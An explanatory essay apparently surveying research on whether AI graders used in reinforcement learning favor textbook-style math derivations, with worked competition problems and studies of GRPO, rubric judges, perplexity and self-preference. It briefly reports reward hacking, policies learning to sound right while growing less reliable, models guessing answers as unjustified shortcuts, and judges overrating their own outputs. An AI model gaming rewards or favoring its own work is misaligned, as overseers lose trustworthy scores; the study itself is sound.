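# Do AI judges favor conventional derivations, and does that narrow how models reason?

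## The claim and the training methods it concerns

Developers teach large language models to reason mainly by reinforcement learning. The model writes many solutions to a problem, some procedure scores them, and training makes solutions like the high-scoring ones more likely. In much of mathematics and programming, the score comes from an automatic check of the answer. Where no such check exists, developers increasingly have another language model grade the solution. One worry is that AI graders may give textbook-style reasoning better marks than equally valid but unusual reasoning, and that models trained on those marks may come to reason in fewer ways.

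A problem from the 2019 AMC 10, an American school competition, illustrates the worry. *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to show two separate strategies for one question. A child has 2 red cubes, 3 blue and 4 green, and builds towers eight cubes high, leaving one cube out. How many different towers are possible?

One solution splits the count by the color of the cube left out. If it is red, the remaining eight cubes can be stacked in $8!/(1!\,3!\,4!) = 280$ orders. If it is blue there are 420, and if it is green 560, for a total of 1,260. The other solution counts towers of all nine cubes. Removing the top cube from a tower of nine leaves a tower of eight, and every tower of eight comes from exactly one tower of nine, because its cubes determine the color of the missing one. So there are as many towers of eight as towers of nine, and a single step gives the answer,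 $9!/(2!\,3!\,4!) = 1{,}260$.

Yang and colleagues do not say which of these is the standard method. Suppose it is the casework, and a model in training writes both solutions. Suppose an AI judge then gives the casework 1 and the nine-cube argument 0.9, perhaps because the argument matches the towers in a single sentence, which looks like a skipped step. Whether the model keeps using the nine-cube argument depends on how the training method uses the scores.

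### How training turns scores into habits

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. The product of these probabilities is the probability that the model writes a given complete solution. The policy is the model under training, viewed as a distribution over complete solutions. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy, and its reward is the number that the scoring procedure gives it. On the cube problem, a policy might use casework in 80% of its rollouts and the nine-cube argument in 15%, and go wrong in the rest. Training changes how often the policy writes the kinds of solutions it already produces, without giving it better ones to copy. An approach that never appears in the rollouts therefore gets no reward, however a judge would have scored it.

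The method that comes up most often in this literature is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem it samples a group of $G$ rollouts and compares each reward with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, "std" is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $A_i$ is the advantage. The update raises the probability of the tokens in a rollout if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. PPO, an older method, trains a second network to estimate how well the policy should do on a problem, while GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. Groups had 64 rollouts per problem in the *DeepSeekMath* run and 16 in the training of the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

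Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 12 of 16 rollouts on the cube problem reach the correct answer, 1,260. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. A correct rollout gets the same advantage whether it uses casework or the nine-cube argument. If all 16 are correct, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that the spread of rewards within a group drives the update, so a group with equal scores contributes nothing.

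If the judge from the example scores those 16 correct solutions, the scores differ again, and only because of the choice of method. The update makes casework more likely and the nine-cube argument less likely, though neither contains a mistake. How far a gap of 0.1 can grow over many such updates, which is worked out later, depends partly on the division by the standard deviation. Not every version of GRPO has that step. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) used a variant that only subtracts the mean, so each score keeps its own scale in the update.

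Clipping and a KL penalty both limit the updates. Clipping limits how much the policy can gain in any one round from changing a rollout's probability. The KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from a frozen copy of itself, usually the model as it stood when training began. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the frozen copy produced the nine-cube argument 15% of the time, abandoning the argument altogether would incur a penalty, though it may be small. *DeepSeekMath* gave the penalty a weight of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* gave it a weight of 0.001 and replaced the frozen copy with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty measured drift only from the latest copy.

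### Where the reward comes from

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) separates rewards that follow a fixed rule from rewards that a trained model produces. The relevant rule-based kind here is the automatic answer check, or verifiable reward. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the policy had to put its final answer in a marked box, where a program could compare it with the known answer; for programming problems, test cases provided the check. The developers placed no constraint on the reasoning in between because they hypothesized that human-defined patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would explore. An answer check gives casework and the nine-cube argument the same reward when they reach the same answer, but it can still favor one indirectly if the policy makes more mistakes in the other.

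A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, built one at OpenAI from 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. The labelers marked a step positive if it was "correct and reasonable" and negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable. They could mark a step neutral if it was technically valid but a poor suggestion. The labels therefore reflect both validity and the labelers' sense of what a sensible next step looks like. The score for a whole solution is the product of the probabilities that each step is correct, so a single step rated 0.8 lowers the score by a fifth.

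Lightman and colleagues used these scores to pick the best of many finished solutions, not for reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* did use a process reward model in GRPO. It normalized the step scores across the group and gave each token an advantage equal to the sum of the normalized scores from that point on. Some process reward models instead predict the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out. This difference matters here because an odd-looking step that usually leads to the right answer should score well on a prediction of success but may not score well on a judgment of whether the step is reasonable.

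Process supervision rewards a chain of thought that humans endorse, which Lightman and colleagues listed as a safety advantage. Some conformity was therefore part of the attraction. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns about a cruder failure, in which step scores reward plausible-looking steps and the policy learns to sound right while becoming less reliable.

An AI judge is a language model that reads a solution and gives it a score, a grade or a preference over another solution. Judges differ in what else they get to read. Some have only general instructions. Others also see a reference solution, meaning a model answer set beside the one under grading, or a marking scheme, which is a list of criteria with points for each and which much of the literature calls a rubric. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write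 the reward from a marking scheme as a weighted sum,

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y),$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ the solution, $c_k$ a criterion, $s$ the score on that criterion and $w_k$ its weight. Such aids make grading more definite, but they can also put one particular route in front of the judge. A scheme for the cube problem that gave a point for each of the three cases would leave the nine-cube argument with nothing to collect, unless the judge had permission to credit an equivalent argument.

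### Why developers use judges at all

*DeepSeek-R1* avoided using trained reward models for reasoning tasks, for sound reasons. Policies learn to exploit such models, raising the score without improving the work (reward hacking). Retraining the reward model to keep up takes computing power and complicates the process.

Answer checks have limits. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, note that a model can reach a correct answer through faulty logic or lucky errors, and that a proof often has no final answer to check. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but most mathematicians and most language models write proofs in prose. Agnihotri and Kapoor add that partial credit and open-ended answers also lack an exact checker.

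Graded scores also help when every rollout in a group fails. A pass-or-fail reward gives all of those rollouts the same score, so GRPO has no differences to learn from. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that this happened in 18.34% of groups when the task was to rewrite queries for a retrieval system. A judge that scores near misses above worse attempts restores those differences.

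*DeepSeekMath-V2* is a clear example of a prover trained on a judge's scores. Shao and colleagues first trained the judge. Mathematical experts scored a sample of machine-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omitted details) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and the judge was rewarded for scoring close to the experts. A judge could do that and still invent faults, so they trained another model to check that the faults were real. The finished judge, working from general criteria and without a reference solution, then supplied the reward for training the prover. The proof's score carried 76% of the weight, and the rest depended on how accurately the prover assessed its own proof. Using heavy computation to solve the problems, the prover solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the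 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

Judge-based training can therefore produce strong provers, and any concern about it has to account for that. Still, a preference for familiar arguments could affect the middle grade, through its "omitted details" criterion. Whether a detail counts as omitted depends on what a reader can fill in unaided, and a judge may fill in the gaps of a standard argument more readily than those of an unusual one.

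The practice has since spread. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller prover using a judge that marks each proof out of seven against a marking scheme written for that problem. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports replacing conventional reward models on hard-to-verify tasks by having the policy itself grade solutions against rubrics. Agnihotri and Kapoor list Kimi K2 and K3 as further cases, and say K3 uses a judge that writes its own rubric and ranks candidates in a tournament of paired comparisons. If familiarity does raise scores, a policy that grades its own work deserves particular attention, because what is familiar to it is presumably close to what it already writes.

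### The claim, link by link

The worry runs together several statements that need different kinds of evidence. Separated, they are:

1. AI judges prefer conventional derivations: they give them higher scores, on average, than unusual derivations that are equally valid.
2. Training amplifies the preference, so that a small gap in scores becomes a large gap in how often the policy uses each approach.
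3. Policies trained this way use fewer approaches than they otherwise would.
4. The loss harms exploration and the solving of new problems.

A derivation is "conventional" here if it uses the method most common in a stated population, which may be textbooks, reference solutions or the policy's own samples. An "approach" is the main mathematical idea of a solution. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the approach from wording, notation and layout, since two solutions can look different on the page but rest on the same idea.

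Any of these statements can be false while the others are true. Judges might be indifferent to method, or they might give unusual solutions lower scores because those solutions contain more gaps, in which case the lower scores are justified. A real preference could also be harmless in training. When a group contains many wrong solutions, a 0.1 difference in score between two correct ones is small compared with the difference between right and wrong, and the KL penalty may keep the policy near its original mix of methods.

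The words "than they otherwise would" matter because reinforcement learning might narrow a policy even when the reward only checks the answer. In that case, the judge's effect is only the narrowing it adds. Measuring that effect requires a second model trained in the same way on a different reward, because comparing one judge-trained model before and after training cannot separate the judge's effect from that of reinforcement learning itself.

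A policy that settles on casework and gets 1,260 every time does no worse on the cube problem, and may do better if it used to get the nine-cube argument wrong. Any harm would appear on a problem with hundreds of cases, where the policy no longer tries to find a matching. Showing that harm would not show that judges caused it, because a policy could stop looking for matchings under any reward. And measuring a preference on a fixed set of solutions, without training, does not show whether it would change any policy.

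## What makes a derivation conventional, and when two derivations differ

Anyone who tests whether judges prefer conventional derivations first has to sort solutions into conventional and unusual ones. How they are sorted depends on which solutions define what is conventional and on when two solutions count as the same approach.

The conventional approach to a problem $x$ is the approach $a$ with the largest share, $q_P(a \mid x)$, of a stated collection $P$ of correct solutions. An approach with a small share is unusual relative to $P$. Merit plays no part in the definition, which can be applied only after $P$ is specified.

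### Whose convention

Education researchers often measure convention against classroom teaching. *Scoring Originality in Mathematical Problem-Solving* (Bahar, Can and colleagues, 2026) studied 520 pupils at an Australian primary school and counted a response as original if it departed from the methods that the teacher or the standards for that grade would prompt. Using fractions is therefore original for a first-grader but may not be for an older pupil.

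When an AI judge is given a reference solution, the collection shrinks to that one solution. The reference's method has a share of 1 and every other method has a share of 0, even the one that most textbooks teach. A judge without a reference has only its training text. Outsiders can rarely inspect that text, but they can prompt the judge to rate how conventional a solution is. A prompt in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) has a judge rate solutions from 1, the "standard method anyone would think of first", to 5, for solutions that reframe the problem or use its tools in a deeply creative way. That scale mixes rarity with merit, as does the usual definition of originality in research on mathematical creativity, which *Towards Generalizable Representations of Mathematical Strategies* (2026) reports is based on how unconventional and insightful a method is. Rarity and merit need separate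 scores because a judge could also undervalue an unusual solution that has no special insight.

The policy's own samples are the most important standard for narrowing, since training reweights what the policy already writes. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard in a training method that favors uncommon correct solutions. A model groups the rollouts for a problem by approach, and a rollout is rare if few others share its group. The method samples eight rollouts per problem, so an approach that appears once has a share of 12.5%. Bahar and colleagues, who also scored their pupils by rarity within the sample, called a solution type rare only if its share was below 5%.

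A triangle problem from Lee and colleagues shows how widely the results of these standards can differ. In triangle $ABC$, $AB = 9$, $BC = 12$ and $AC = 15$. The bisector of the angle at $C$ meets $AB$ at $D$, and the task is to find $CD$. Six correct solutions sampled from Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, all first use the angle bisector theorem to get $AD = 5$ and $DB = 4$. Four then apply a formula for the length of an angle bisector, one uses Stewart's theorem (which relates the sides of a triangle to a line drawn from one corner), and one uses the law of cosines twice.

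None of the six solutions uses the shorter method, which is to apply Pythagoras' theorem. Because $9^2 + 12^2 = 15^2$, the angle at $B$ is a right angle, so $CD$ is the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs 4 and 12, and $CD = \sqrt{160} = 4\sqrt{10}$. Four of the six solutions include the fact that the triangle is right-angled but don't use it. A school textbook would probably use Pythagoras' theorem here, but among these samples that method is unusual and the bisector formula is conventional. A judge that favored textbook methods would therefore push this model toward Pythagoras' theorem, while one that favored what the model usually writes would push it away.

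Such disagreements may be uncommon. When Bahar and colleagues scored the same pupils by classroom criteria, by rarity in the sample and by expert opinion, the scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.89. But the pupils were inventing arithmetic problems with a given answer. Each score also covered all of a pupil's responses, so the standards could rank pupils similarly and still disagree about a particular solution.

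### Valid, rigorous, clear and short

A solution is valid if its conclusion follows from its steps, rigorous if it states and supports every step it needs, and clear if its intended reader can follow it. Its brevity is measured by word count. A conventional solution can lack any of these qualities. For example, two of the four bisector-formula solutions to the triangle problem place the right angle at $A$, when it is at $B$. Neither uses this false statement in its later calculation, so both still reach the right answer.

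A judge that takes marks off for the misplaced right angle is correcting an error. Lowering a score for a missing step or an unreadable page doesn't show a preference for convention either, as long as the judge would do the same to a conventional solution with the same fault. One way to test this is to remove a comparable step from a conventional solution and an unconventional one, then compare the deductions. If the judge penalizes the gap only in the unconventional solution, it is favoring convention, even if it gives rigor as the reason.

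Deciding which gaps are comparable is hard. A step that needs no comment in a familiar argument may need a sentence of explanation in an unfamiliar one, and a fair human marker would ask for that sentence too, so some difference in the marks deducted is legitimate. Length also makes comparison difficult. The Pythagorean finish takes one line, so a judge that prefers long answers would mark it down for being short, and an experiment that ignored length could mistake this for a preference about approaches.

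### When two solutions use different approaches

Lee and colleagues count two correct solutions as different approaches if they diverge meaningfully in at least one of three respects:

- **Mathematical tools:** the techniques a solution uses, such as algebra or geometry.
- **Structural definitions:** how it sets the problem up, for instance with an auxiliary function or by direct substitution.
- **Representational viewpoint:** the perspective it takes, such as coordinates or classical geometry without them.

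Hu and colleagues use the equation $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$ as an example. One solution puts the coefficients into the quadratic formula, writes $x = \frac{5 \pm \sqrt{25 - 24}}{2}$ and simplifies step by step. Another uses the same formula but goes straight to $x = \frac{5 \pm 1}{2}$. These are two layouts of one approach. A third solution factors the left side into $(x-2)(x-3)$ and sets each factor to zero. Hu and colleagues call this a different path because it uses a different tool.

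Lee and colleagues might disagree. To find problems that admit several approaches, they had a judge model apply a "simplicity rule", under which a problem that reduces to writing and solving one standard equation, even a quadratic, has a single approach. Their definition depends heavily on the word "meaningfully", and on easy problems it can group together methods that most algebra teachers would distinguish.

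A harder problem gives more room to apply the definition. This one is from the 2024 AIME, an American math competition. A triangle with $AB = 5$, $BC = 9$ and $AC = 10$ is inscribed in a circle. The tangents to the circle at $B$ and $C$ meet at $D$, and the line $AD$ crosses the circle again at $P$. The task is to find the length of $AP$.

A geometric solution adds the midpoint $M$ of $BC$. The line $AD$ is a symmedian, the mirror image of $AM$ in the bisector of the angle at $A$, so the angles $BAP$ and $MAC$ are equal. The angles $APB$ and $ACB$ are also equal because both stand on the chord $AB$. Triangles $ABP$ and $AMC$ are therefore similar, which gives $AP/AC = AB/AM$. The formula for a median gives $AM = 13/2$, so $AP = 10 \cdot 5 / (13/2) = 100/13$.

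An algebraic solution introduces an unknown, $PB = x$. By a property of the symmedian, $PB/PC = AB/AC$, so $PC = 2x$. Ptolemy's theorem, which links the sides and diagonals of a four-sided figure in a circle, gives $9 \cdot AP = 5 \cdot 2x + 10 \cdot x = 20x$. The law of cosines in triangle $BPC$ gives $81 = \frac{169}{25}x^2$. So $x = 45/13$, and again $AP = 100/13$.

Coordinates work too, although Hu and colleagues do not list them among their five human solutions. With $B$ at $(0,0)$ and $C$ at $(9,0)$, $A$ is $\left(\frac13, \frac{4\sqrt{14}}{3}\right)$ and the tangents meet at $D = \left(\frac92, -\frac{27\sqrt{14}}{11}\right)$. Substituting the points $A + t(D - A)$ into the equation of the circle gives $t = 0$, which is $A$, and $t = 88/169$, which is $P$. Since $AD = 325/22$, $AP = \frac{88}{169} \cdot \frac{325}{22} = \frac{100}{13}$ again.

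The three solutions differ in every respect that Lee and colleagues name. The first adds a midpoint, uses similar triangles and treats the problem as one about shapes. The second introduces an unknown length, uses Ptolemy's theorem and treats the problem as one about lengths. The third places the figure on a grid, uses the equation of a circle and treats the problem as one about coordinates. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that Hu and colleagues started from, found two of the five human methods in 32 attempts. It did not find the similar-triangles argument.

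Human write-ups can also be wrong. Another of the five gives the length of the tangent from $D$ as $R/\cos A$, where $R$ is the radius of the circle, but it should be $R \tan A$. A judge that used this write-up as its reference solution would be comparing correct work with an incorrect solution.

Distinct approaches are harder to count when solutions overlap. Hu and colleagues list four human ideas for a problem about coloring the edges of a two-by-two grid red or blue so that every square has two sides of each color. All four reach 82 through the same breakdown by the number of red interior edges, $1 + 16 + 48 + 16 + 1$, and two are nearly the same casework under different names. A judge using Lee and colleagues' prompt would probably merge those two, since its instructions are to group solutions if a single sentence could explain why they work, and to merge when in doubt. People also find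 such cases difficult. Annotators agreed on 91% of algebra pairs but only 67% of pairs in geometry and in counting.

### Unusual or unsound

Lee and colleagues compare only correct solutions. Some solutions reach the right answer without clearly justifying it, and calling all of these unusual approaches would be too generous.

Brute-force enumeration is the easiest kind of derivation to defend. *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025) describes several ways to add the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss's method makes 50 pairs that each sum to 101, a geometric argument halves an area, and a computer can add the numbers one by one. All three establish that the sum is 5,050. The paper treats Gauss's pairing as the creative method, although it has long been standard in textbooks. Adding the numbers one by one is dull but leaves no gap in the reasoning. Enumeration becomes unsound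 when it stops at the first candidate that fits and leaves others untested.

Guessing an answer and checking it is sound, however the guess was made, if the check rules out any other answer. A solver can try small whole numbers in $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$, find that 2 and 3 work, and stop, because a quadratic equation has at most two roots.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes an opposite case from chemistry, in which a model had to identify a thallium salt. The model recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that the metal makes up 81% of its mass, as the problem required, and stopped. It never computed the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) and thallium nitrate (77%), which would have failed the same check. In another solution, which Ren and colleagues accept, the model first derived an equation linking the masses of the metal and its partner, then tried iron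 and used the equation to rule out the other candidates.

Extrapolating from small cases is a respectable way to find an answer, but it is unsound unless a proof follows. One model listed the first terms of a sequence, 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, recognized a known type of sequence built on multiples of a fixed number, and guessed that the number was the golden ratio. It checked the guess only against the terms it had, which many other rules also produce, and gave no proof.

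On this view, a solution is sound if its written steps, together with the standard theorems it cites, rule out every other answer. Soundness doesn't depend on how many people would have solved the problem that way.

### Shortcuts on science benchmarks

Ren and colleagues studied how often models reach correct answers by shortcuts. They collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from competitions and from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written to be very hard. Three language models then voted on whether each solution was a shortcut, without seeing the reference answer. No model voted on its own work. Experts with doctorates labeled 300 solutions to check the panel's votes. The panel agreed with the experts about 75% of the time, missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions the experts cleared.

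The share of correct answers reached by shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, which was deliberately included as a weak model. Shortcuts were also more common on harder problems. Across all answers, right or wrong, the panel flagged shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam.

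These figures depend on a two-part definition of a shortcut: it replaces an essential step with a strategy outside the set that experts accept for the problem, and it does not independently establish the answer. Ren and colleagues say that a method is not a shortcut just because it differs from the reference solution, and they accept exhaustive case analysis. Still, the first part of the definition depends on what experts accept, which is a kind of convention, and a solution with sound reasoning can fall outside it.

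Ren and colleagues' leading example is a problem that gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, and multiplied runs of six primes until one matched. They call this a shortcut because it replaces the intended number theory and because, in their view, the match shows only that the candidate fits. But a whole number has only one factorization into primes, so no other six primes could have that product. If the model made no arithmetic errors, the match proves its answer is correct. The problem may be a poor test of number theory because a search can solve it, but the search is still a valid solution.

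Most of what the panel flagged is harder to defend. In mathematics, 44% of the flagged solutions guessed a formula, 25% guessed an answer and 8% extrapolated a pattern. Numerical search and enumeration, the categories most likely to include complete arguments, made up about 16%, and a far smaller share in physics and chemistry. The categories are rough, since an earlier version of the detector chose the same category as the experts less than half the time. Still, they suggest that only a minority of the shortcuts are unusual but valid solutions.

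Ren and colleagues also tried forbidding shortcuts. They gave three of the models four versions of an instruction, each of which let the model decline to answer. The figures are percentages of 1,008 solutions.

| Instruction | Correct | Flagged | Correct and not flagged | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 22.3 | 34.7 | 0.0 |
| Avoid a list of shortcuts | 38.3 | 10.5 | 34.8 | 13.2 |
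| Prove the answer is the only one possible | 37.6 | 9.6 | 34.1 | 16.5 |
| Force the answer; exhaustive search only where intended | 39.8 | 12.6 | 35.1 | 13.1 |
| Name the method first, then mark each step as derived or guessed | 33.3 | 6.9 | 31.3 | 22.5 |

Models mostly gave up when they could not use a shortcut. Ren and colleagues conclude that the lost score had never reflected real ability, because the share of answers both correct and unflagged hardly changed. That share excludes every flagged solution by definition, however, so it would leave out the search for the six primes both before and after the ban. The stable share shows that models seldom found an expected derivation to replace the shortcut, but it cannot show that the shortcuts were unsound. On competition mathematics, some models did find a replacement, and the share rose from 51.9% to 56.2% when they had to prove that the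 answer was the only one possible.

A judge that supplies rewards can discourage bad reasoning by marking down the thallium guess, but it discourages a valid method if it also marks down a complete search. An early, single-model version of the detector wrongly flagged some complete case analyses as brute-force enumeration. Flagging rates also vary by model. On one sample of 300 solutions, Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26%, and GPT-5.2 flagged 46%.

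## Why a grader might favor familiar solutions

An AI judge could score the nine-cube argument lower than casework for several reasons, even though both are valid. It may favor text that is easy for it to predict, or it may have learned a preference for conventional solutions from people. It may overlook errors in solutions that resemble its own. Or it may have learned, correctly, that unusual solutions are wrong more often. Most of the relevant experiments used chat answers, exam questions or code, so they provide only indirect evidence about derivations.

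### Predictable text

A language model can assign a probability to every token of a text, including a text it did not write. Perplexity condenses these probabilities into one number:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T\right)^{-1/T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the solution, and $p_t$ is the probability of token number $t$, given the problem and the tokens before it. The perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of 1/2, and 4 if every token has a probability of 1/4. Text that resembles a model's training data tends to have low perplexity, as does the model's own writing.

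The idea that judges favor such text comes from *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025; first released in 2024). The paper starts with self-preference, the tendency of a judge to overrate its own answers, and uses data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models. GPT-4 as judge agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. In one case, a user asked for a list of blue items, and GPT-4 preferred its own list, which opened with a disclaimer that it could not see physical objects.

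To test whether predictability explained self-preference, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared judges' choices with people's in each group. They left out GPT-4 because they could not obtain its token probabilities. Four of the six remaining judges favored the lower-perplexity, or more predictable, answer more strongly than people did, and newer Llama models did the same. For most judges, the pattern was similar whether or not one of the answers was their own. They concluded that self-preference is largely a preference for familiar text, which includes the judge's own.

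In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect between models of the same family. Models from four open families judged pairs of answers to 194 prompts, and no model judged its own answers. The researchers compared how different judges rated the same answers, because a judge might prefer its own family's answers simply because they were better. On average, a family's answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge in the same family than from the other judges. Those answers were also more predictable to that judge, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for answers from other families. Adding predictability to the statistical model cut the same-family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues caution that the predictable answers may also have been better in ways that their controls missed, so this does not prove that predictability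 caused the effect.

Other results suggest that perplexity is only part of the explanation. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had judges decide whether an output met each item on a list of criteria. In LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, each criterion was a hidden test that the code either passed or failed, so the correct verdict was objective. They measured self-preference by dividing how often a judge wrongly passed its own failures by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

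For nine judges, they also sorted outputs by perplexity and recomputed the ratio among the most predictable quarter. If perplexity explained everything, that ratio would have been close to 1. It was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on a medical benchmark and 0.94 on an instruction-following test. The ratio was more closely related to whether the judge recognized its own work. On LiveCodeBench, it was 1.88 for outputs the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for its other outputs.

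Pombal and colleagues show that perplexity cannot fully account for self-preference in code, but they do not show that judges ignore perplexity when they wrote neither solution, as is usual when a separate judge grades a policy. Sorting solutions into quarters by perplexity is also a coarse control, because a judge's own outputs may still be the most predictable ones within a quarter.

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether perplexity explains why judges favor answers in English. They had judges choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to an exam question, with the two answers in different languages. They then compared the strength of a judge's preference with the gap in perplexity between the answers. The correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference strength. The language of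 the answer explained more, especially for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba. Still, a correlation of this size is not negligible, because many other things affect a judge's choice, including whether it can answer the question correctly. Even a weak preference could matter if training applied it thousands of times.

These studies all measured the familiarity of the text, not of the method. Perplexity averages over every token, and an unusual idea may take up only a few of them. Suppose a solution has 300 tokens, each with a probability of 1/2, so its perplexity is 2. If ten tokens that introduce an unexpected idea have a probability of 1/100 instead, the perplexity rises only to about 2.3. Layout and wording can easily make a larger difference. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) notes that Llama 3's short, conventionally structured solutions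 were more predictable to most models than DeepSeek's long chains of reasoning, which often backtrack.

A judge that favors low perplexity might therefore score the nine-cube argument in textbook prose higher than casework in odd notation. Awuni and colleagues suggest an experiment that varies predictability while holding quality fixed. For derivations, that would mean rewriting one argument in more and less predictable prose. A second comparison would change the argument and keep the perplexity the same.

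### A taste learned from people

People like what is familiar too, and language models learn from their ratings. Psychologists have found that repeated exposure to something makes people like it more, and that text which is easy to process seems truer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that these tendencies affect the ratings that developers use to train chat models. They call the effect typicality bias and write the rating of an answer as

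$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness and $\epsilon$ is noise. The term $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the answer under a base model, which has learned from raw text but not from ratings. If $\alpha$ is positive, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets the higher rating.

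To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues needed answers of equal merit. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. It gave them 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn differences in score into chances of winning. For answers $A$ and $B$ with equal true usefulness, it gives

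$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha \Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in their average log-probability per token. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. At 0.57, an answer with half the perplexity of its rival would win about 60% of the time. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for differences in correctness gave somewhat lower estimates, 0.46 and 0.49.

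Of two equally correct answers, though, the more typical one may also be clearer or more complete. In that case, raters were right to call it more helpful, and part of $\alpha$ reflects merit. The raters were also judging the helpfulness of chat answers, and a grader checking a proof might pay less attention to how naturally it reads.

Zhang and colleagues ran a simpler check on four more datasets, this time without controlling for correctness. The preferred answer was the more predictable one in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model. In one dataset labeled by GPT-4 rather than people, the figure was about 58% to 60%, so at least one AI judge tended to prefer the more predictable answer, as human raters did.

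A judge could inherit this taste in two ways. Most chat models are trained on human preferences before anyone uses them as judges, and developers may also train a judge directly on human scores. Shao and colleagues, for example, rewarded their judge for matching the scores of mathematical experts. If those experts were more forgiving of standard arguments, the training rewarded the judge for the same leniency. Inheritance alone would not explain why the judges in Wataoka and colleagues' study favored predictable text *more* than people did. Either training exaggerated the human taste, or the models' preference had another source.

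Research on human experts shows that familiarity does not always help a piece of work. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment inside a grant competition at an American medical school. They had 142 researchers each score 15 randomly assigned proposals from a pool of 150 short proposals on diseases of the hormonal system. The researchers rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it.

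A proposal counted as novel if it combined keywords that had rarely or never appeared together in the medical literature. With other features of the proposals held constant, the most novel scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel. The most novel fifth accounted for most of this penalty. Among the less novel proposals, a little extra novelty raised the score. Boudreau and colleagues think experts misread ideas outside the established framework, but they cannot rule out that highly novel proposals have worse prospects.

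Boudreau and colleagues also measured how close each proposal was to the evaluator's own research. Evaluators gave the closest proposals about one point less than the most distant ones, so familiarity lowered the score. Because evaluators were assigned to proposals at random, this effect is easier to interpret as causal than the penalty for novelty. The researchers suggest that specialists notice more of a proposal's flaws.

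An AI judge might likewise be harsher on conventional solutions, at least on flawed ones. If it knows casework thoroughly, it may catch a missing case that it would have overlooked in a less familiar method. The analogy is limited because a grant reviewer has to predict how research will turn out, while a judge of a finished proof can check each step.

### Solutions like the judge's own

Lu and colleagues studied how models check one another's work, using 37 models and nine sets of problems, including competition mathematics, Sudoku and science questions. A verifier model judged a solution correct or incorrect, and the researchers checked its verdict against known answers or rules.

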